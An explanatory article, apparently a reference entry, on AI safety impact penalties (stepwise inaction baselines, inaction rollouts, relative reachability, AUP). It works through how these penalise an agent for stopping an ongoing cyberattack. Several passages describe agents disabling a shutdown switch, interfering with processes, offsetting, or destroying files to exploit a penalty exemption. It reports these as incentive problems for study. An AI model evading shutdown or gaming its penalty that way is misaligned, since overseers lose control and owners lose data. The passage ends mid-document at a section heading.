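# How stepwise inaction baselines and inaction rollouts penalise defence against an ongoing attack

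## What are a stepwise inaction baseline and an inaction rollout?

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward when the agent makes the world differ from some reference state. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because a reward function seldom covers everything its designer cares about. A reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't account for a vase in the robot's path, and a program rewarded for removing a computer virus can get its full reward even if it deletes files it had no need to touch. Designers can't list every forbidden outcome in a complex environment, so the penalty discourages change in general and relies on the task reward to outweigh it for the changes the task needs.

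A method that penalises an agent for changing the world needs a baseline to measure change against. The stepwise inaction baseline is one such baseline. It compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing at its last step. An inaction rollout extends that comparison into the future by predicting what follows if the agent keeps doing nothing. A few papers between 2018 and 2020 developed both ideas and tested them in small simulated worlds of vases, conveyor belts and sushi. They fix real problems there, but they also cause problems for an agent that has to stop an attack in progress.

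### The penalised reward

The papers use the standard model of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards), the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, and the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a task reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

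The no-op, written $\varnothing$, is the action of doing nothing for one time step. It has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rest of the world keeps changing during a no-op, so belts keep moving and people keep walking about.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

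$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state that the penalty compares with the actual state $s_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that number counts against the task reward. The order inside the brackets matters because some measures give a different value when the two states are swapped. In their review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use the same form with $\lambda$ for the weight, and note that it covers most proposals in the literature.

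A penalty, unlike a ban, lets an agent make irreversible changes when the reward is large enough. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a hurry could save a little time by walking through a vase, and a suitable $\beta$ makes the penalty larger than that gain. In another, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large the reward. But somebody has to choose the weight $\beta$. If it is too low, the penalty doesn't restrain the agent, and if it is too high, the agent doesn't do its job.

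### Three baselines

The simplest reference is the starting state, the world when the agent was switched on, $s'_t = s_0$. This baseline works as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid, the sushi environment, to show what happens otherwise. After every action, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square closer to a hungry human at the far end, who eats whatever arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to touch the sushi.

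The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop the human from eating the sushi. Once the human has eaten it, no state that contains uneaten sushi can be reached again, and a comparison with the starting state penalises the agent for that loss no matter who caused it. With this baseline and either of the two main deviation measures (defined below), the trained agents took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8.

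This is interference: stopping a process in the world merely to keep the penalty low. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later gave the idea a formal definition. Delete the task reward, so that the agent collects only what the impact term pays or charges. Let $\pi'$ be the default policy, for instance doing nothing for ever, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total that a policy $\pi$ collects from the start. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy $\pi$ beats the default,

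$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In the sushi environment, with the starting state as reference, grabbing the dish is such a policy.

The obvious fix is to let the reference world change too. The initial inaction baseline, $s^{(0)}_t$, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so an empty belt no longer counts as a deviation, and the agents in the experiment left the dish alone. Lindner and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who imagined a world where nobody ever turns the agent on. The weakness of this baseline is that the penalty continues for as long as the difference lasts. An agent might earn its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. It can then stop the penalty by putting the vase back. Undoing one's own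 effect to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline, written $s^{(t-1)}_t$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing (a no-op) instead of its last one. After ten steps, the starting-state baseline is the world at step 0, the initial inaction baseline is the world at step 10 after ten no-ops, and the stepwise baseline is the world at step 10 after the agent's first nine actions and one no-op.

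This gives the penalty two properties that Turner and colleagues wanted. First, it applies to each action only once, at the step where the agent takes it. Rescuing the vase incurs a penalty at that step, but one step later the rescue is part of the past in both the actual world and the baseline world, so the agent has nothing left to offset. Second, a no-op always incurs zero penalty, because doing nothing is also the baseline.

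Turner and colleagues also read each of the three baselines as an assumption about where a good state of affairs comes from. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that somebody had already arranged the world well. One who uses the initial inaction baseline trusts the processes that were running when the agent arrived. One who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that such processes, including other people's activity, keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, and that the agent should let them, which seems sensible for a restaurant.

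### Two ways to measure the deviation

A baseline provides a state to compare with the actual one, but the penalty also needs a measure of how much the two differ. One early proposal measured how hard it is to get back from the actual state to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is then the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so it gives an agent that has to break one no reason to spare the rest.

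Relative reachability, which the DeepMind group first published in June 2018, counts lost options instead. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the plainest version it is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ at all and 0 if it cannot; in the discounted version it shrinks by a factor $\gamma_r$ for every step the trip takes. With $N$ as the number of possible states, and $x$ running over all of them, the measure is

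$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big),$$

the average drop in reachability relative to the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example in an appendix, using a room with two vases. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose the agent breaks the first vase, while in the baseline both are whole. All four states are reachable from the baseline. From the actual state, the agent can no longer reach "both whole" or "only the second broken", so it has lost two of the four states and the deviation is 1/2. If it had broken both vases, it would have lost three of the four and the deviation would be 3/4, so breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty.

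The $\max(0, \cdot)$ in the formula makes this a decrease-only penalty, which counts options that the agent has lost relative to the baseline and ignores options that it has gained. Replacing it with the absolute value $|\cdot|$ gives an absolute penalty, which counts both gains and losses. If we swap the two states in the example, so that the first vase is broken in the baseline and whole in the actual world, the decrease-only deviation is 0 but the absolute deviation is still 1/2.

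Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the method from *Conservative Agency*. It replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still do at other goals?" The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one the agent learns a Q-function, $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$: the discounted total of reward $R_i$ that the agent would collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its very best for $R_i$. The penalty adds up how far the action shifts these values away from what a no-op would leave:

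$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The stepwise inaction baseline sits inside this formula, in the term with $\varnothing$. Since the size of Q-values is arbitrary (doubling a reward function doubles them and changes nothing about the best policy), Turner and colleagues divide by a yardstick taken from the agent's present situation,

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

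and the agent then maximises

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s,a).$$

A designer may also choose the penalty of some mild action as the yardstick.

In a made-up example with two auxiliary goals, the agent could collect 10 on one and 20 on the other after a no-op, or 12 and 15 after the action it is considering. The absolute changes are 2 and 5, so PENALTY is 7. SCALE is 30, so the agent's reward falls by about $0.23\lambda$. A decrease-only version would count only the 5, and the reward would fall by about $0.17\lambda$. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute version for a reason related to agents that avoid being shut down.

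SCALE gives the weight $\lambda$ a fixed meaning in at least one important case. In most of the paper's test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and no auxiliary goal is worth anything after that. The Q-values for the action that reaches the goal are therefore all zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and a task reward of 1 shrinks to $1 - \lambda$. With the default weight of 0.67, the agent still gets 0.33 and goes to the goal. Above $\lambda = 1$ it never goes to the goal, and this holds across different grids and auxiliary sets. The experiments used random auxiliary functions, thirty by default, though five were enough to keep the agent from causing damage in one test world. I would not rely too much on that number outside grids of this size.

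Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and penalises only losses. AUP takes less computation, since relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. With either method, the deviation measure can hide a fault in the baseline. The forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarises both lines of work, describes the deviation measure as a filter for the baseline's properties. In the sushi environment, for instance, the older measure, which penalises difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, produced no interference even with the starting state as the baseline. This is because the agent can't get back to the starting state once the belt has moved, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does.

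### Why the comparison had to look ahead

Because the stepwise baseline looks back only one step, it avoids offsetting but misses any effect that takes longer than one step to appear.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, and the vase will fall off the end two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact both in the actual world and in the baseline, where the agent kept hold of it, so there is almost no penalty. At the next step, the baseline starts again from the current state, in which the vase is already on the belt. The vase therefore breaks in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalised for the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues used a starker version in 2020, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and a broken vase is the default outcome by the time it lands.

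Inaction rollouts close this gap. An inaction rollout is a predicted sequence of states in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty compares two rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. In the belt example, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but survives in the rollout from the baseline state, so the agent is penalised for the action that put the vase on the belt.

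The March 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper, which took over the stepwise baseline from AUP, folds the whole future into one figure. For any value $V$ (the reachability of some state, say, or the attainable score on some auxiliary goal), the rollout value of a state $s$ is

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(\text{state after } k \text{ no-ops from } s).$$

The deviation measure then works as before, with $RV$ in place of $V$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1, so $RV$ equals $V$ when $V$ never changes. Let $V$ be 1 while the agent could still end up with an intact vase, and 0 once the vase has broken. In the baseline rollout, $V$ stays at 1, so $RV$ is also 1. In the actual rollout, $V$ is 1 for $k=0$ and $k=1$ and 0 afterwards, which gives $RV = (1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. The loss is therefore $\gamma^2$, or 0.98 for $\gamma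 = 0.99$, whereas the one-step comparison gave a loss of roughly 0. If the vase took ten steps to fall, the loss would be $\gamma^{10}$, about 0.90.

Turner and colleagues arrived at rollouts from a slightly different problem. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables a switch within its first two steps, and a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. Disabling the switch at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing nothing at the first step is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, nearly as much, because a Q-function is calculated as if the agent acts optimally for the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which here means disabling the switch then. The difference is exactly 1. If the comparison were with a world in which the shutdown happens, the difference would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's default $\gamma$ of 0.996. A rollout removes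 the second chance to disable the switch by making the agent stay idle after the first step in both branches.

The planning agents in the AUP experiments compare outcomes at only one later time step. They model an action followed by no-ops until time step 9, model no-ops alone over the same period, and compare the auxiliary values at the two end points. The number of no-op steps used for such a comparison is the rollout horizon, and a horizon of zero means no rollout. Krakovna and colleagues grant that this method is simple to compute, but it misses whatever happens after the chosen step. Either variant needs a model good enough to predict how the environment changes when the agent does nothing. The definition in *(In)action rollouts*, another forum post, allows any fixed policy in place of the no-op.

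Inaction rollouts did not fully solve the problem of delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent plans to close the door behind it. Once the agent is outside with the door open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the penalty gives the agent no reason to go back and close the door. For this reason, they recommended the initial inaction baseline, despite its problem with offsetting. A few months earlier, Vika (2020) had described the choice of baseline as a tradeoff in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

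Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. For Krakovna and colleagues, it is what happens by default, which may well be bad but is not a side effect of the agent's actions, because the agent did not cause it. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, and they point out that doing nothing while driving on a highway is not safe. The two readings agree in the sushi restaurant because the default there, a person having lunch, is also safe. Suppose the threat is an intruder instead of the wind. The attack is already under way when the agent takes its next action, a no-op lets it continue, and the rollout includes its later effects. This raises the question of how large a penalty an agent would receive for stopping the attack.

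## Why does an attack already under way count as the default?

Suppose an intruder is deleting the folders on a company's file server one by one, and a security agent with an impact penalty can cut the intruder's connection. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the reference for the agent's next action is the server after one no-op, with another folder gone. The inaction rollout continues from there until the server is empty. Cutting the connection saves the remaining folders, so the actual state differs from the baseline and the agent can incur a penalty for the difference.

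This follows correctly from the formula, which compares two states and what the agent could still do from each. The formula has no term for who started the deletion or whether anybody wanted it, so the baseline includes an intruder deleting a server's files in the same way as it includes a diner eating a meal.

### Cause without value

Researchers left that term out on purpose. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that the inaction baseline separates what the agent caused from everything else that happens. Any difference from the world where the agent does nothing counts as the agent's doing. In one of her examples of interference, which comes close to an attack, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible stops a human who walks in and would break a vase. When options disappear through no act of the agent, she said, "we still want to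 allow that to happen".

Under the formal definition, an agent that cuts off the intruder just to keep the files available is also interfering, so the task reward has to justify any defence.

A forum user called adamShimi questioned this in 2020, in the comments on the baseline post by Vika, Krakovna's name on the forum. He observed that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as a pedestrian's death. He suggested that an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline, so that the agent is penalised for changing a good one and has reason to act when it is bad. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default and isn't meant to indicate what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to do without. Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*,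 asked how anyone would know what should happen.

adamShimi still felt a difference between killing someone by doing nothing and not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna agreed that impact measures make no such judgement. She compared the do-nothing baseline to an agent that nobody ever deployed. If someone dies in the meantime, the death is not that agent's responsibility and not part of its impact. She thought his intuition came partly from the verb "killing", which already implies responsibility.

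Her argument works well for a cleaning robot that happens to be in the building during a burglary, but less well for a security agent, which is deployed to stop attacks. It also gives a reason not to penalise an agent for ignoring an attack, but no reason to penalise it for stopping one. The agent is penalised for stopping an attack because an absolute penalty treats every difference from the baseline alike. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post on an alternative approach, had already objected to this symmetry in other impact measures, which penalise an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one.

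*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) later describes the baseline in the same terms. It notes that the side-effects literature uses its baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, whereas the paper's own reference value is for judging how badly an agent has performed.

Comparing actions with inaction can make ordinary defensive measures in a computer network count as side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with pricing the risks of such agents, calls an action side-effect-bearing if it changes the probabilities for the next state of a designated external component, compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once. The listed components include security permissions, which change when the agent revokes an intruder's stolen permissions, and production systems,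 which change when it takes an infected server offline. Each of these actions counts as a side effect unless the agent can undo it freely and at once.

### Cars that crash by default

Most published examples of a harmful default involve driving, because a moving car needs constant control and a no-op amounts to letting go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. Krakovna's slides for a 2019 talk, put online by the Future of Life Institute (2019), use the same road to illustrate the open question of whether the stepwise baseline can work at all where the default outcome is bad.

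On such a road, every turn of the wheel prevents a crash, so every turn departs from its baseline. The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, but at the next bend the baseline contains a new crash, and the driver is penalised again for avoiding it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) extends the problem to any task that requires a sequence of actions over time and in which a sudden interruption does harm. Holding off an intruder who keeps trying is such a task.

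In Krakovna's red-light example, the agent creates the danger itself. It has to drive along a straight road from A to B, where it gets a reward. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed without further action. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. As with the open front door, the agent incurs the penalty for the predicted harm at the start, when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. One step later, a no-op leads to the collision, so driving through the light incurs no further penalty. Krakovna expects that braking would probably incur one, because it leaves the car stationary and the pedestrian alive, and neither is true in the baseline.

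The initial inaction baseline gives the right answer in this case, since a car that never set off hits nobody. It doesn't help the security agent, because the intruder broke in without the agent's involvement and deletes the files in that baseline too. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human and does nothing from the first step onward, the car can still crash. Starting the baseline earlier in the agent's own history doesn't remove an attack that somebody else began.

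Stuart Armstrong took the red-light example as evidence that impact measures need some understanding of what they measure, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking off is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She thought the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, and the deviation measure should deal with the size of the effect, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. But size alone doesn't distinguish a death from a rescue. Once the death is the default, an absolute penalty that treats the death as a large change also treats the rescue as one.

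Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, applied the driving problem to other people on the road. Krakovna had suggested stepwise inaction as the natural way to define an agent's impact on a person. Shah objected that this compares the world with one in which all the other drivers go comatose, causing accidents and traffic jams. By this measure, other drivers have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. He preferred to compare what the agent does with what the person expected it to do, so that ordinary driving has roughly zero impact and a driver who passes out has a large one.

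Krakovna accepted that the stepwise baseline has problems and is probably not the final answer. She said she should have called inaction in general the natural comparison, and that the initial inaction baseline would compare with a driver who never left the garage. She added that Shah's version needs a lot of information from the human, whose expectations may not be well defined. Shah replied that in her version the roads are always empty, so if you can't drive at 120 miles an hour, that would count as everybody else's impact on you. His baseline was meant to describe what people find impactful. He had no strong opinion on which baseline is best for preventing catastrophes, although he thought the driving example counted against stepwise inaction there too.

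The two proposals lead to opposite results for the file server. The owner of a security agent expects it to defend the server, so by Shah's standard the agent has a large impact if it stands by. Krakovna's proposal compares the outcome with a server that never had a working security agent. That server also loses its files, so standing by does not count as a large impact.

In a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, his forum post on the AUP experiments, Turner mentions the odd result that a driving agent incurs a penalty at each step for not crashing. He blames the choice of inaction policy and thinks the stepwise form itself is sound. The two are separate choices, since a stepwise comparison can use a policy other than the no-op. If the baseline policy followed the road, steering round a bend would match it and incur no penalty.

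Krakovna and colleagues had suggested the same replacement, but warned that a policy like "follow the road" is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Some later methods leave the designer to decide what a good default is, a decision Krakovna wanted the baseline to avoid. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy, and Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, assume a safe default policy, such as braking. Turner had asked adamShimi how anyone would know what should happen, and that question applies to Turner's own remedy too.

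*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, partly because it guarantees zero penalty for a no-op. That guarantee makes sense when nothing is wrong, but it also means that an agent that does nothing during an attack incurs no penalty.

### The pallet

Turner and colleagues tested how agents treat a process already in motion. In a grid called Interference, a pallet moves left towards a human, and the agent blocks the pallet if it touches it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent represents a robotic factory assistant that shouldn't impede the workers, so the researchers counted blocking the pallet as the side effect. They subtracted 2 points for it from a performance score that the agent never observed. An agent that blocked the pallet and then reached the goal therefore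 scored −1 instead of 1. The researchers describe the fault as interfering with "changes already underway in the world".

Of the seven agents compared, only the AUP variant with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. An ordinary learner with no impact penalty also let it through, so the result is evidence that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no new reason to block the pallet. The test doesn't measure how strongly the penalty would discourage an agent that had a good reason to block it.

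If the pallet carried a bomb, the researchers would have to reverse their score and take the 2 points from every agent that let it through. The agents' training could stay the same, because their random auxiliary reward functions don't depend on whether the human wants the delivery. If everything on the grid moved as before, the agents would learn the same behaviour. The six that originally passed the test would now fail it, and only the one that originally failed would protect the human. If the explosion also destroyed part of the grid, the agent would have fewer options after a no-op, so blocking the pallet would be an even larger deviation from the baseline.

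### Free damage

A harmful default also means that the agent isn't penalised for some of the damage it causes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent on the winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash that follows a no-op.

Even if the agent steers safely round the bend, a decrease-only penalty doesn't penalise it for tipping out the coffee, because nothing is lost relative to a wrecked car. An absolute penalty even encourages the spill. If the intact car and the full cup count as one option each, and the crash leaves neither, an agent that steers safely deviates from the baseline by 2. Emptying the cup as well reduces the deviation to 1, which halves the penalty.

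The same reasoning applies to the server. If the intruder is about to wipe it at the next step and the agent wipes it first, the files are gone in both the actual state and the baseline, and the agent pays nothing for their loss. Rollouts extend this exemption to slower attacks. Let $V$ be 1 while the agent could still save the files and 0 once they are gone, and let $n$ be the number of further no-ops before the intruder finishes. The rollout from the baseline is then worth $1-\gamma^n$. If the agent has wiped the server itself, the rollout from the actual state is worth 0, so the loss is

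$$RV(s'_t) - RV(s_t) = 1-\gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is about 0.03 if the intruder is three steps from finishing and about 0.10 if he is ten steps away. If nobody is attacking the server, the loss from wiping it is 1. Without a rollout, the loss during the attack would also be 1, as long as the files were still there after one no-op. When the penalty compares only the end points of two rollouts, as in the AUP experiments, the loss is 0 if the intruder finishes by the last step.

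An agent could benefit from this exemption if its task reward depends on getting the intruder off the server quickly and the quickest way is to reformat the disk. Designers add an impact penalty to discourage this kind of carelessness with files, but during the attack the penalty for losing them is close to zero. An absolute penalty can even favour reformatting over a careful eviction, because the files survive the eviction but are lost in the baseline.

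Whether the agent did harm by wiping the server depends on the definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The owner was going to lose the files anyway, so the agent did her no harm. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm, and here the agent's own command deleted the files. The stepwise penalty follows the counterfactual account, comparing the agent's action with a no-op.

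There is a good argument for exempting some damage. Vaskov and colleagues use a training method that keeps raising the penalty until the agent stops violating a safety constraint. If the agent is also penalised for violations it could not have avoided, the penalty grows without limit and learning becomes unstable. But their test for what is unavoidable is stricter than a comparison with a no-op. They argue for a harsh penalty as long as some course of action could still satisfy the constraint, and a smaller one as that possibility fades. An agent that wiped the server when it could have saved the files by cutting the connection would be penalised heavily by this standard, but would receive little or no penalty with a no-op as the default.

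## How large is the penalty for a single defensive action?

An agent that wipes a server during an attack can avoid nearly all of the penalty for doing so, while an agent that saves the server is penalised. A small fictional example shows how large that second penalty is. The arithmetic is this reference's own, not the result of a published experiment.

A company has ten servers, and an attacker permanently takes one at every step. The defending agent can do nothing (the no-op), block one step of the attack, or evict the attacker, which ends the attack for good. The only auxiliary value, $V$, is the number of intact servers. The penalty is absolute. For now there is no inaction rollout, so the penalty compares only the states right after the action.

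Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also used a single auxiliary value in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They ran AUP with one randomly generated reward function in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and the agent still avoided many side effects. The server example instead uses a value that measures exactly what the attacker takes, and some of the more extreme numbers below depend on that.

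### Blocking and evicting

At the first step, a no-op leaves nine servers and a block leaves ten, so the penalty for blocking is $|10-9| = 1$. An eviction also leaves ten servers, so it receives the same penalty, even though it removes the attacker and a block holds him off for only one step.

The penalties for blocking and evicting the attacker differ from the next step on. After a block, the attacker is still there, so the baseline again contains nine intact servers and another block adds another penalty of 1. Ten steps of blocking therefore add up to a penalty of 10. After an eviction, a no-op leaves all ten servers intact, so the agent can do nothing and its total penalty stays at 1.

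Without discounting, the total penalty for blocking can also grow without limit. Twenty blocks incur a penalty of 20, twice the number of servers the company owns, because the penalty counts a server again each time the agent saves it. The driver on the winding road likewise incurs a new penalty at every bend. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocking forever incurs a total penalty of 100.

Without a rollout, the penalty favours eviction, as the company would want, but it gives the agent no reason to act quickly. If the agent does nothing for three steps and then evicts the attacker, its penalty is still only 1, and the three lost servers add nothing to it. A longer horizon changes the penalty for an eviction.

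### The penalty equals the harm averted

Suppose the attacker takes $m$ servers per step. A no-op leaves $10-m$ and a successful defence leaves 10, so stopping one step costs

$$|10-(10-m)| = m.$$

The penalty is the number of servers that the defence saved at that step. A defence that saves fewer servers therefore gets a smaller penalty, and one that fails completely gets none. Evicting the attacker also prevents later losses, but a comparison without a rollout doesn't count those.

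If there is no attacker and the agent destroys $m$ servers itself, the penalty is $|(10-m)-10| = m$, because a no-op would have left ten. This is the same penalty as for saving $m$ servers from an attack. The two cases differ only in sign, which the absolute value removes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites work that measures performance relative to no optimisation at all. On such a scale, with the no-op as zero, an agent that saves $m$ servers would score $+m$ and one that destroys $m$ would score $-m$.

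Krakovna and colleagues tested a small rescue of this sort, in which an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt. With the initial inaction baseline, every absolute penalty they tried led agents to put the vase back on the belt, while with the stepwise baseline agents left it off. We can't infer much about the size of the penalty from this result, because they tried eight values of the weight $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. They also warn that penalising all differences can impede desirable change more than penalising only decreases.

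Choosing a smaller weight reduces the penalty for defence, but it reduces the penalty for vandalism by the same factor. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty treats oxygen and poison the same, so the controller may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic. With a high weight the controller shuts the plant down, with a low one it may release the poison, and no weight in between makes the penalty depend on which waste is harmful.

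They also point out that the weight may have to convert units. In the server example, the unscaled penalty is measured in servers and the task reward in points. With a weight of 0.1, each server of difference from the baseline, in either direction, subtracts a tenth of a point. If the designer measured $V$ in files instead, with a thousand files on each server, the same block would receive a penalty of 100 points.

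### What SCALE does to a rescue

AUP deals with arbitrary units by dividing the penalty by SCALE, the total auxiliary value after a no-op. During the attack SCALE is $10-m$, so stopping one step has a scaled penalty of

$$\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}} = \frac{m}{10-m}.$$

In the quiet world a no-op leaves all ten servers, SCALE is 10, and destroying $m$ of them has a scaled penalty of $m/10$.

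| Servers saved or destroyed ($m$) | Penalty without SCALE, either case | Scaled penalty for saving them | Scaled penalty for destroying them in a quiet world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | undefined | 1.00 |

For one server, the penalties in the two cases are nearly the same. Saving five servers, half the company's total, incurs the same penalty as destroying all of them in peacetime. Saving nine incurs nine times that penalty. At AUP's default weight of 0.67, this takes about 6 points off the agent's reward, which may be enough to make it give up the defence. For ten servers, SCALE is zero and the formula is undefined.

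The penalties for blocking small attacks also add up. If the attacker tries to take one server per step and the agent blocks every attempt, the total penalty is 1.00 after nine blocks and 1.11 after the tenth. An agent that destroyed all ten servers in a single step, with no attack under way, would receive a smaller penalty.

Under SCALE, the penalty for an eviction also grows as servers are lost. With $k$ servers still intact and one at risk per step, the scaled penalty is $1/(k-1)$, which is 0.11 with ten servers left, 0.25 with five and 1.00 with two. An agent that waits is therefore not penalised for the servers it loses, but it is penalised more for saving the rest.

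AUP uses Q-functions rather than a count of servers, but the ratio is the same. Suppose the auxiliary reward is one point per intact server at every step after the action. After a no-op, the best policy for that reward evicts the attacker one step later and keeps the remaining servers forever. The Q-values are then $10/(1-\gamma)$ with the defence and $(10-m)/(1-\gamma)$ without it, and dividing by SCALE cancels the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without SCALE, the penalty for saving a single server would be 250 at the default $\gamma$ of 0.996.

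### Losses have a ceiling and gains do not

The imbalance in the table holds for any set of non-negative auxiliary values. Write $u_i$ for the value of auxiliary goal $i$ after a no-op and $v_i$ for its value after the action, and assume that the $u_i$ are not all zero. Each absolute change is the sum of a loss and a gain, at least one of which is zero:

$$|v_i-u_i| = \max(0,\,u_i-v_i) + \max(0,\,v_i-u_i).$$

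Since $v_i$ is never negative, the loss on goal $i$ cannot exceed $u_i$. An agent can't lose more than it would have had. Adding up over all goals and dividing by SCALE gives

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\,u_i-v_i)}{\sum_i u_i} \le 1,$$

with equality only when the action reduces every auxiliary value to zero. Reaching the goal in most of AUP's test worlds is such an action.

No such limit applies to the gains. If an action only produces gains, its scaled penalty is

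$$\frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i u_i} - 1,$$

and this grows without bound as the values after a no-op approach zero. In the example with $m = 9$ it is $10/1 - 1 = 9$. Capping the auxiliary values doesn't help, because a cap limits the numerator and the trouble comes from the denominator.

Turner and colleagues allow this version of SCALE only when all auxiliary rewards are positive, which prevents division by zero but still allows very large ratios. If the designer adds 0.01 to $V$ to satisfy the condition, stopping an attack on all ten servers has a scaled penalty of 1,000.

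The ceiling on losses applies to each action separately. An agent that destroys the ten servers one at a time in a quiet world incurs a total penalty of $1/10 + 1/9 + \dots + 1$, about 2.9, because SCALE shrinks with the number of servers.

A large penalty for gains has a purpose. Turner and colleagues chose absolute changes partly so that an agent would be penalised for evading its own shutdown, which is also a gain relative to the no-op. An agent that evades shutdown and an agent that defends against an attack both keep something they would have lost by doing nothing. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the other party is an operator with a right to switch the agent off or an intruder.

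### Other yardsticks

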